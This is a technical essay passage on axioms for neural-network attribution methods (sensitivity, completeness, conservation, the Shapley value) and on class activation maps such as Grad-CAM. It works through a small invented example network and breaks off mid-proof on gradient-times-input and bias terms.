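# Sensitivity and Conservation Axioms for Attribution Methods, and the Class Activation Maps Adjusted to Meet Them

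## Heatmaps, class scores and the example network

An attribution method takes one input and one output of a model and gives each part of the input, or each feature inside the model, a number that stands for its contribution to that output. This number is called an attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the result as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of input feature xᵢ to the prediction, relative to a reference input called the baseline. For an image classifier, the attributions belong to pixels or patches, and people usually show them as colours laid over the picture, which make a heatmap.

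People want heatmaps mostly because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. It did well on further pictures from the search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%. Heatmaps showed that its predictions depended on faces and hairstyles. It had learned to use these features because 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

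In the X-rays used in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so a network could predict the disease fairly well just from where an image came from. The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, and it recognised 99.95% of the National Institutes of Health test images. Heatmaps of single images highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but other regions also revealed the hospital. In a sample of 100 images, an average of about 36 of the heatmap's 49 cells were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. The token stood out only after the researchers adjusted the heatmaps to emphasise the strongest regions, so somebody who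 saw only the adjusted versions could easily have concluded that the network relied on the token alone.

Heatmaps are now routine in medical imaging research. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that Grad-CAM and its variants, which belong to the family described below, were the most common methods, and that few of the studies measured how good the attributions were. In the systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of 76 recorded uses of an explanation method. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, 163 of the 305 studies listed as explaining a model after the fact used visual methods.

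The quality of a heatmap is hard to measure because, when it highlights a strange region, the fault may lie with the network or with the method that drew the heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would reliably distinguish the two, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have. Later researchers have judged heatmap methods by versions of two of these axioms, sensitivity and conservation. Even a method that satisfies them gives only a partial account of the network. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) write in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that a heatmap offers a compact view of the evidence but "is not a complete explanation of a neural network".

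### From picture to class score

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At each position, each filter multiplies the numbers in the patch beneath it by its weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−1) = 0. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) writes the output of filter k on a patch x as max(wₖ·x, 0), which becomes max(wₖ·x + bₖ, 0) with the bias included.

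Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, or channel. The numbers are called activations, and a large activation means that the filter's pattern is strongly present at that position. Later layers take earlier feature maps as input, so their filters respond to larger and more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but their grids tend to be coarser. Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and location, and heatmap methods usually start there. These layers have low resolution. In VGG-16, a standard classifier in these experiments, the last convolutional layer has a grid of only 14 by 14.

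The rest of the network turns these feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit and written S. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Attribution methods for classifiers mostly explain the score rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the reason in a related setting, the search for an image that a network would assign strongly to a given class. It points out that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. For example, if two classes have scores of 14 and 12, the first has a probability of about 0.88. If the second score falls to 9, the probability of the first rises to about 0.99, although its own score is still 14.

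Two operations on the score are used repeatedly below. The first is the gradient of S with respect to an activation, which is the rate at which S changes when that activation changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. A gradient of 2 means that raising the activation by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients for all activations in a single backward pass, so they take little computation. But a gradient only describes small changes from the current activations. A larger change can push the input of some ReLU past zero, and the rate is different from there on.

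The other operation is removal, in which researchers overwrite a feature with a baseline value that stands for its absence and record how far the score falls. They can't simply delete the feature because every network input must have a value. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that people assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For object recognition, they suggest a black image as the baseline. Zeiler and Fergus used an early version of removal in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering portions of an image to find out which parts of the scene affected the classifier's output.

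The usual baseline for a feature map is zero at every position. This is a natural choice after a ReLU, since the filter also outputs zero wherever its pattern is missing. However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, and one blank feature map among hundreds of normal ones could be just as unusual.

### Class activation maps

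A class activation map, or CAM, is a heatmap made by adding up a layer's feature maps. In the form that Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, use to compare methods, the map has the value

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(x, y)

at position (x, y), where Fₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ is a single weight for the whole of it. The feature maps supply the locations, and the weights express how much each one matters for the class in question. Nearly all the argument between CAM methods is about how to choose the weights.

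*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original CAM, which takes its weights from the network itself. The method depends on global average pooling (GAP), a layer that replaces each feature map by its mean. Lin and colleagues had proposed GAP as a substitute for the large fully connected layers at the end of earlier classifiers, which are prone to overfitting. In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, a linear classifier directly follows the pooling layer, so the class score is a weighted sum of the means with one weight per feature map. The original CAM applies the same weights to the unaveraged feature maps.

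To see why this works, suppose a grid has two positions, left and right, and two feature maps, F1 = (4, 1) and F2 = (0, 3). Their means are 2.5 and 1.5. If the linear classifier has weights 1 and 2 for some class and no bias, the class score is 2.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 5.5. The class activation map is 4 + 2 × 0 = 4 on the left and 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 on the right, and its mean is also 5.5. The two values match because the order of averaging and weighting doesn't matter, so the map is an exact breakdown of the score by position.

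Whether a map adds up to the class score depends on how the pooled value is defined and whether the final layer has a bias. Zhou and colleagues write the pooled value as a sum over positions rather than a mean, which changes the weights by a constant factor and makes the map add up to the score. They also set the final layer's bias to zero, remarking that it has little or no effect on classification. Fu and colleagues keep the bias in their account of such networks, so the map adds up to the score minus the bias.

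The maps were good at locating objects. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. With some tuning of how they picked the boxes, their best network, trained only on class labels, had a top-5 error of 37.1% on a standard localisation benchmark (an image counts as an error if none of five guesses has both the right class and a well-placed box). AlexNet, an older network whose training had included hand-drawn boxes, had an error of 34.2%.

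The original CAM works only on networks with a particular architecture. To use it on existing networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, a pooling layer and a linear classifier, then retrain. VGGnet's first guess was then wrong for 33.4% of images, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, the share rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. Grad-CAM computes the weights from gradients, so it also works on networks without this structure.

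The picture that a user finally sees is rarely M itself. Three steps of post-processing are common:

- **ReLU.** Negative values in the map become zero. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative regions probably belong to other classes in the image, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step.
- **Upsampling.** Interpolation stretches the coarse grid to the size of the image. Zech and colleagues worked with 7 by 7 maps and images of 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves one number for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the smooth outlines of such a heatmap are largely the work of the interpolation.
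- **Rescaling.** The software shifts or stretches the values to fill the colour scale, often by dividing by the maximum.

Each step can change the sum of the map's values. With weights 1 and −2 in place of 1 and 2, the small case above gives the map (4, −5), which sums to −1. After the ReLU, the map is (4, 0) and sums to 4. After division by the maximum, it is (1, 0) and sums to 1. Fu and colleagues therefore state their axioms for the map M before these steps, and the calculations with the example network also use this unprocessed map.

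### The example network

The same two feature maps, F1 = (4, 1) and F2 = (0, 3), serve as the starting point for a slightly more complicated network. It is an invention for the purpose of illustration. Nobody trained it, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand. Between the feature maps and the class score it has two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(2·F1(left) + F2(right))

h2 = ReLU(F2(right) − F1(right))

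S = h1 + h2 + 1

With the given activations, h1 = ReLU(8 + 3) = 11 and h2 = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, so the class score is 11 + 2 + 1 = 14. The final 1 is a bias, which remains when every activation is zero. The table gives the score after each removal, with zero as the baseline.

| Activations | h1 | h2 | S | Drop from 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and F2 present | 11 | 2 | 14 | – |
| F1 set to zero | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
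| F2 set to zero | 8 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

Removing F1 lowers h1 by 8 but raises h2 by 1, because F1(right) had been reducing h2. The net drop is 7. Removing F2 lowers h1 by 3. It also lowers the input to h2 by 3, from 2 to −1, but the ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so h2 falls by only 2. The total drop is 5.

The gradients follow from the same formulas. Both hidden units have positive inputs, so for small changes each ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and the score is 2·F1(left) − F1(right) + 2·F2(right) + 1. The coefficient of F2(right) is 2 because that activation feeds both hidden units. F2(left) appears in neither formula, so changing it never affects the score. The gradients are therefore (2, −1) for F1 and (0, 2) for F2. They hold only while both hidden units have positive inputs. If F1(right) rose above 3, for instance, h2 would be zero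 and the gradient for F1(right) would change from −1 to 0.

The original CAM does not apply to this network. In a GAP network, every position of a feature map affects the score at the same rate, and CAM uses that rate as the map's single weight. Here, F1 raises the score on the left and lowers it on the right, so any single weight for F1 has to be a compromise between 2 and −1.

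## Sensitivity and conservation as different papers define them

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms after finding the usual experiments ambiguous. One popular test randomly changes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score falls, but, as with any removal, the score may fall because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn around the object, but a network may also use the surroundings. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf. If the network relies on the leaf, a correct heatmap will do badly on this test.

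Axioms avoid these problems because they are conditions on the method itself, which can be checked with algebra without knowing the correct heatmap for a particular picture. But researchers have to agree on the conditions, and they haven't. "Sensitivity" and "conservation" each refer to several requirements of very different strength, so a method can meet one version and fail another with the same name.

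### Sensitivity(a), Sensitivity(b) and completeness

Let f(x) be the model's output for the input x, f(x′) its output for the baseline x′, and aᵢ the attribution of feature i. For a classifier, f is the class score S. Sundararajan and colleagues state Sensitivity(a) for pairs that differ in a single feature:

if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then aᵢ ≠ 0.

Sensitivity(a) is a weak requirement. It fixes neither the size nor the sign of aᵢ, so an attribution of −0.001 is acceptable for a feature that raises the score by 10. It also applies only to unusual pairs. A photograph differs from a black image in nearly every pixel, so the axiom places no condition on the heatmap for that pair. It is mainly useful for ruling methods out, since a single pair where the differing feature wrongly gets zero attribution shows a violation.

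Sensitivity(b) covers irrelevant features:

if f does not depend on feature i, then aᵢ = 0.

Economists call the same condition "dummy" in cost sharing, where the problem is to divide a project's cost among its participants. In the example network, F2(left) is a dummy because it appears in neither hidden unit, so its attribution must be zero whatever value F2(left) takes.

Completeness is a condition on the total:

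Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a sanity check, especially valuable when people use the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top class. They recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. In the example network, if the features are the two feature maps and the baseline sets both to zero, the attributions must add up to 14 − 1 = 13. Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks computing the same function must get the same attributions.

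Two well-known methods use completeness under other names, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show by putting the axioms of many methods into one notation. DeepLIFT compares the activation of every unit with its activation on a reference input. Its axiom, summation-to-delta, requires the contributions to add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is the same equation. SHAP approximates the model around one input by

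g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Its axiom, local accuracy, requires g to equal f(x) when every feature is present, so φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x). Since φ₀ is the output at the baseline, subtracting it from both sides gives completeness again. In the example network φ₀ is 1, and the attributions of the two maps have to supply the other 13.

### Conservation

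Conservation has no baseline term. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to split the output itself among the pixels:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ.

Bach and colleagues require the attributions of the units in each layer to add up to f(x). This makes sense for the classifiers they had in mind, which output a positive number if an object is present and a negative one if it is absent. An output of zero then means maximal uncertainty, and the attributions explain how far the output is from zero.

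Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, break this down further, into a rule for single units. Each unit passes its whole attribution down to the units that feed it, and each of those adds up what it receives. They compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. If the rule holds at every unit, the total stays the same from the output to the input. (Confusingly, they also use the phrase "sensitivity analysis" for something unrelated to Sensitivity(a), namely taking the square of each gradient as the attribution. In the example network these squares are 4, 1, 0 and 4. They add up to 9, which is neither the score nor the change in it.)

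Bach and colleagues warn that conservation alone does not guarantee a unique or meaningful attribution. Their counterexample is a model whose output is the sum of a bias and one term per feature. Suppose the bias is zero and the terms are 5 and −3, so the output is 2. Dividing the output in proportion to the terms' absolute values gives attributions of 2 × 5/8 = 1.25 and 2 × 3/8 = 0.75. These add up to 2, as conservation requires, but the second feature gets a positive attribution even though it lowers the output. The obvious attributions, 5 and −3, also add up to 2.

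*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that conservation, which lacks a baseline term, contradicts Sensitivity(b) if both must hold for all models. For example, a model that outputs 5 for every input depends on none of its features, so Sensitivity(b) requires every attribution to be zero, but conservation requires the attributions to sum to 5. Completeness holds for this model because it subtracts the baseline output, so the attributions must sum to 5 − 5 = 0.

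Models are rarely constant in practice, but they often have biases. When Bach and colleagues apply conservation to the model in their counterexample, they give each feature its own term plus an equal share of the bias, so a feature whose own term is always zero still receives that share. The example network's score of 14 includes a bias of 1. Conservation requires F1 and F2 to account for all 14 points, including the one that remains when both are removed.

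### The version for class activation maps

In adapting the axioms to class activation maps, Fu and colleagues treat each feature map as one feature. The attribution of map k is its total contribution to the heatmap, Σ wₖFₖ(x, y) over all positions. Their Sensitivity axiom requires

S(all maps) − S(all maps except k) = Σ wₖFₖ(x, y) for every k,

where removing a map means setting it to zero. Their Conservation axiom requires the whole heatmap to add up to S. The reasoning behind the pair is that a map whose removal causes a large drop must be important, and that the feature maps, not unexplained factors, should account for most of the score.

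Fu and colleagues cite Sundararajan and colleagues for Sensitivity, but their requirement is much stronger than Sensitivity(a). It applies to every feature of every input and fixes the exact value of each attribution, whereas Sensitivity(a) only rules out a zero attribution in a special case. "Removal sensitivity" is a better name for it. With the same baseline, it implies both earlier axioms. If the input differs from the baseline only in feature i, removing that feature produces the baseline, so the attribution is f(x) − f(x′), which is nonzero whenever the outputs differ. Removing a feature the model doesn't depend on doesn't change the output, so that feature's attribution is zero.

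The table shows the axioms applied to the example network, where a₁ and a₂ are the attributions of the two feature maps and the baseline is zero.

| Axiom | Source | Condition on a₁ and a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | Sundararajan and colleagues | None, since both maps differ from the baseline |
| Sensitivity(b) | Sundararajan and colleagues | None, since both maps affect the score |
| Completeness | Sundararajan and colleagues | a₁ + a₂ = 13 |
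| Conservation | Bach and colleagues | a₁ + a₂ = 14 |
| Removal sensitivity | Fu and colleagues | a₁ = 7 and a₂ = 5 |

Even removal sensitivity constrains only the total for each map. F1 must receive 7. Its activations are 4 on the left and 1 on the right, so a single weight puts 5.6 on the left and 1.4 on the right. But F1(right) lowers the score, because h2 would be 3 instead of 2 without it. F1's part of the heatmap therefore meets removal sensitivity but is positive at a position where F1 counts against the class.

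### Which axioms imply which

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a strengthening of Sensitivity(a). Suppose that x and x′ differ only in feature i and that f(x) ≠ f(x′). By completeness, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). The other features have the same values in x and x′, so their attributions are zero. Feature i's attribution aᵢ is therefore f(x) − f(x′), which is nonzero, as Sensitivity(a) requires.

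The step about the other features is an extra assumption, though, because completeness fixes only the total. A method that always gives the whole difference f(x) − f(x′) to the first feature satisfies completeness, but it violates Sensitivity(a) when only the second feature differs from the baseline, because that feature gets nothing. SHAP rules this out with a separate axiom, missingness, which requires zero attribution for any feature that equals its baseline value. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, satisfies missingness because each of its attributions has xᵢ − xᵢ′ as a factor, so the implication holds for that method.

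Sensitivity(a) does not imply completeness, even together with missingness. Doubling all the attributions of a complete method keeps the nonzero ones nonzero, so Sensitivity(a) still holds, but the total is now twice what it should be. The removal drops, a less artificial example, also satisfy Sensitivity(a), but in the example network they add up to 12 instead of the 13 that completeness requires.

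Sarpong and Commey map these relationships in their taxonomy of 105 works. They, too, derive Sensitivity(a) from completeness without mentioning missingness, though they stress that the argument works only when a single feature differs. When several features differ, completeness guarantees only that at least one of their attributions is nonzero, and it could be any of them. They give plain gradients as an example of a method that satisfies Sensitivity(a) but not completeness. This seems to be a slip, because their own comparison table doesn't list plain gradients as satisfying Sensitivity(a), and Sundararajan and colleagues had already given a counterexample.

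The taxonomy also derives completeness from layer-by-layer conservation. This is right only if the baseline's score f(x′) is zero, because conservation makes the attributions sum to f(x), while completeness requires them to sum to f(x) − f(x′). In the example network, no attribution can satisfy both. The remaining entries are less contentious. Summation-to-delta implies completeness because the two are the same equation. Lipschitz stability, which limits how fast attributions can change as the input changes, implies continuity, which only forbids sudden jumps. Implementation invariance is independent of symmetry preservation, the requirement that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions.

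### Why removal sensitivity and conservation conflict

Removal sensitivity fixes every attribution, so none can be adjusted if their total is wrong. The simplest cases have two features, both equal to 1, and a baseline of zero.

Let f be max(x₁, x₂), with both features equal to 1. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1 because the other feature is still present. Sensitivity therefore requires both attributions to be 0, which undercounts the features, since conservation requires the attributions to add up to 1. If f is min(x₁, x₂) instead, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both attributions must be 1 and they add up to 2. Removal counts the same point twice because the output needs both features.

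An ordinary ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The baseline score is zero for both functions, so it doesn't cause the failure, and removal sensitivity conflicts with completeness here as well.

For two features, the gap between the sum of the drops and the total that completeness requires is

f(x₁, x₂) − f(0, x₂) − f(x₁, 0) + f(0, 0).

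This quantity measures the interaction between the features. It is zero when the effect of removing one feature doesn't depend on whether the other is present.

| | Output | Output with both removed | Drops | Sum of drops | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Example network | 14 | 1 | 7 and 5 | 12 | −1 |

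The example network falls short of conservation by 2 points. One point is the bias, which no removal changes. The other comes from an interaction in h2, where the ReLU cuts off part of the effect of removing F2. Without that ReLU, the drop for F2 would be 6, and the two drops would add up to 13.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, cover both requirements with a single property, Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the drop in output when all n are removed together. This is removal sensitivity when n = 1 and completeness when n is the total number of features. An ideal method would satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n.

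In general, none of the methods Ancona and colleagues examined can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. If features i and j interact, the drop in output from removing both differs from the sum of the separate drops. Sensitivity-1 then fixes the attributions aᵢ and aⱼ at values that violate Sensitivity-2. Ancona and colleagues present this as a consequence of non-linearity, but a non-linear function whose features don't interact avoids the conflict. For example, x₁² + x₂ equals 11 at (3, 2), and its removal drops of 9 and 2 add up to 11.

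They also measured how far real networks are from the ideal. For each set size n, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and calculated the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual change in output, then averaged over about a thousand inputs. Attributions from removing one feature at a time did best for small sets, and their correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. The methods generally disagreed, except on a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. There, all the methods gave equivalent results and the correlation was at its maximum for almost all set sizes, which suggests that each word contributed more or less independently.

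An experiment on handwritten digits illustrates interaction in practice. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image one by one, in the order of their attributions. At first, removing pixels in the order given by single removals changed the output faster than using the order from integrated gradients. After about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. The researchers suggest that many pixels in the middle of the image matter as a group although each matters little alone, as with max(x₁, x₂). Similarly, when they covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, only the larger squares produced a heatmap that focused on the main subject.

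### The Shapley value

One way to settle the conflict is to remove the features one at a time until none are left and give each feature the drop in output its removal causes. These drops always add up to f(x) − f(x′), since the process starts at f(x) and ends at f(x′), but each feature's drop can depend on the order of removal. In the example network, removing F1 and then F2 takes the score from 14 to 7 to 1, so F1 gets 7 and F2 gets 6. Removing F2 first takes the score from 14 to 9 to 1, so F2 gets 5 and F1 gets 8.

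The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. F1 gets (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5 and F2 gets (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, which add up to 13. For d features, the formula is

aᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ],

where T runs over all sets of features that exclude i, |T| is the number of features in T, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present, minus the baseline output. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when the features in T are there. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T outlast feature i. With two features, both possible sets get a weight of 1/2.

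The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players. As Sarpong and Commey set out, he showed that it is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v of the whole group, which for attributions is completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every group get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who never makes a difference gets zero.
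- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Removal sensitivity is not on the list, and the Shapley value does not satisfy it. In the example, F1 has a Shapley value of 7.5, although removing F1 lowers the score by 7. This loses some information, as max and min show. At (1, 1), both functions have Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2, so one can't tell from these values whether either feature would have been enough alone, as with max, or both were necessary, as with min. The removal drops distinguish the two functions, since they are 0 and 0 for max and 1 and 1 for min. The drops are therefore more useful for finding out what a network would do without a feature, even though they don't add up to the score.

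The Shapley value also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), only x₂ differs from the baseline, so it gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. They argue that both results are valid because they answer different questions, and that researchers should always report the baseline with the heatmap.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for each of the 2ᵈ possible sets of d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features. A convolutional layer can have hundreds of maps. In practice, people approximate the values by averaging each feature's contribution over a random sample of orders.

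### Are completeness and sensitivity too restrictive?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues are a poor foundation because they leave too little freedom. Their paper uses the name Sensitivity for Sensitivity(b). Their argument starts with a model that uses only one feature. Sensitivity(b) requires every other feature to have zero attribution, and completeness then requires the one used to receive the whole change in output, so the two axioms fully determine the attributions.

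The next step adds linearity, which here means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. A smooth model can be split into a constant, a linear part and a remainder, which contains everything due to curvature. The constant gets zero. The linear part is a sum of one-feature models, so its attributions are already fixed. If one splits the model at the input and uses a baseline of zero, they equal the gradient times the input. Any method that satisfies the three axioms must therefore give

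aᵢ = (gradient for feature i) × xᵢ + (attribution of the remainder).

For inputs between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the remainder's attributions have length at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and the constant L limits how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly. They conclude that all such methods resemble gradient times input and may share its faults, such as tending to act like an edge detector.

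The algebra is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the remainder is small, and the bound does little to ensure that. The bound grows with the number of features, which for images is in the tens of thousands. It also grows with curvature, which is a serious problem for ReLU networks because a ReLU has a sharp corner. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the corner, then shrinking the width of the smoothed region to zero. But if the slope rises from 0 to 1 within a width of 0.01, the curvature must reach at least 100, and it increases without limit as the width shrinks. The bound therefore goes to infinity as the smoothed network approaches the real one.

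Requiring a finite constant L excludes integrated gradients, the method the axioms were meant to support. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For example, the output of the function 0.01 × sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its partial derivatives are always 100 and −100, so its attributions are also 100 and −100. Raising the frequency increases the size of the attributions without limit, so no finite L exists.

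The axioms also don't force different methods to agree. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that they give different results for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. They say that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective". If anything, completeness is too permissive. Requiring both removal sensitivity and conservation is too restrictive, because no attribution can satisfy both on a function as simple as max.

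Taimeskhanov and Garreau also argue that the axioms are brittle, since small changes to them produce contradictions. The contradiction from dropping the baseline is a good reason to prefer completeness to conservation. Another example, which uses a strong form of symmetry, is less persuasive. Strong symmetry requires x₁ and x₂ to get equal attributions in the model x₁ + x₂ for every input, even when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 9, so its clash with the other axioms is a reason to reject it. A third example shows a real limit. The same attributions can't describe both the effect of small changes and the whole output, because completeness conflicts with giving zero to any feature the model ignores near the input. For example, a model that outputs 1 for positive x₁ and 0 for negative x₁ is flat around x₁ = 5, so x₁ would get zero there, but with a negative baseline completeness requires a total of 1.

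Their alternative keeps only linearity from the original axioms. The user chooses attributions for very simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and adds those attributions together to get the attributions for any other model. This makes the user's choices explicit, and particular choices reproduce some existing methods. In the simplest version for two features between 0 and 1, each feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range.

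For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, this gives x₂ an attribution of 1/2, the average of x₁, although the model ignores x₂. Subtracting the model's overall average output from both attributions would reduce x₂'s attribution to zero. The framework permits that correction but doesn't require it, so a user who wants irrelevant features to get zero attribution has to impose that condition separately.

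## Plain gradients and gradient times input

The simplest way to attribute a class score is to assign each pixel the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues introduced these heatmaps for image classifiers as saliency maps. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, or by the activation if the features lie inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this product a reasonable starting point because people who debug linear models routinely look at each coefficient times its feature's value, and the gradient is the closest thing a deep network has to a coefficient. Both methods are quick to compute but violate Sensitivity(a).

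### Saturation

The counterexample of Sundararajan and colleagues is a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises linearly from 0 at the baseline, x = 0, to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU outputs 0. At the input, x = 2, the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. But x is the only feature, and the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, so Sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero attribution.

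This problem, known as saturation, also occurs with several inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, uses the example of a network equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs equal to 1. Both gradients are zero, and removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, as with max(x₁, x₂). Gradients and single removals therefore give neither input any credit, although the two inputs together produce the whole output.

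Gradient times input can also give attributions that are far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the attribution are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so x gets an attribution of 10.1. Averaging the gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does, fixes both problems.

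### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other methods change what happens at the ReLUs during the backward pass. Deconvolution comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, and Simonyan and colleagues showed that it is essentially backpropagation with a different rule for ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules into guided backpropagation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives a formula for each rule, and in words they are:

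| Method | The signal passes back through a ReLU if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the ReLU's input was positive |
| Deconvolution | the signal itself is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see which part of an image activates a particular neuron, so they dropped negative signals, which belong to neurons that reduce this activation. The pictures were much cleaner, especially for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling (a layer that keeps only the largest activation in each small region), where deconvolution produced no recognisable structure. But features that lower the score also contribute to it, and these methods can miss them.

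The function f above outputs 1 minus the ReLU's output, so the signal propagated back to the ReLU is −1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both discard negative signals, so they give x zero attribution at every input, even at x = 0.5, where the plain gradient is 1. At x = 2, guided backpropagation would discard the signal whatever its sign, because the ReLU is off.

Sundararajan and colleagues first explain the failure by saying that both methods pass signals back only through active ReLUs. That is true of guided backpropagation, but deconvolution ignores whether the ReLU was active. Their appendix gives the reason that covers both, using the network

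ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

With x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The gradient for x₂ is correctly −1, but both methods discard the negative signal and assign x₂ zero attribution.

### The bias term

Gradient times input also violates completeness. In the first example the attribution is 0, although the output rose by 1. For ReLU networks, there is an exact formula for what is missing from the output. Fu and colleagues prove that for any layer

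S = Σ (gradient × activation) + bias term,

where the sum runs over all activations in the layer. To get the bias term, one multiplies the bias of every unit in the later layers by the gradient of S with respect to that unit, and adds up the results.

The proof starts at the class score and moves down one layer at a time, with each ReLU counted as a layer of its own:

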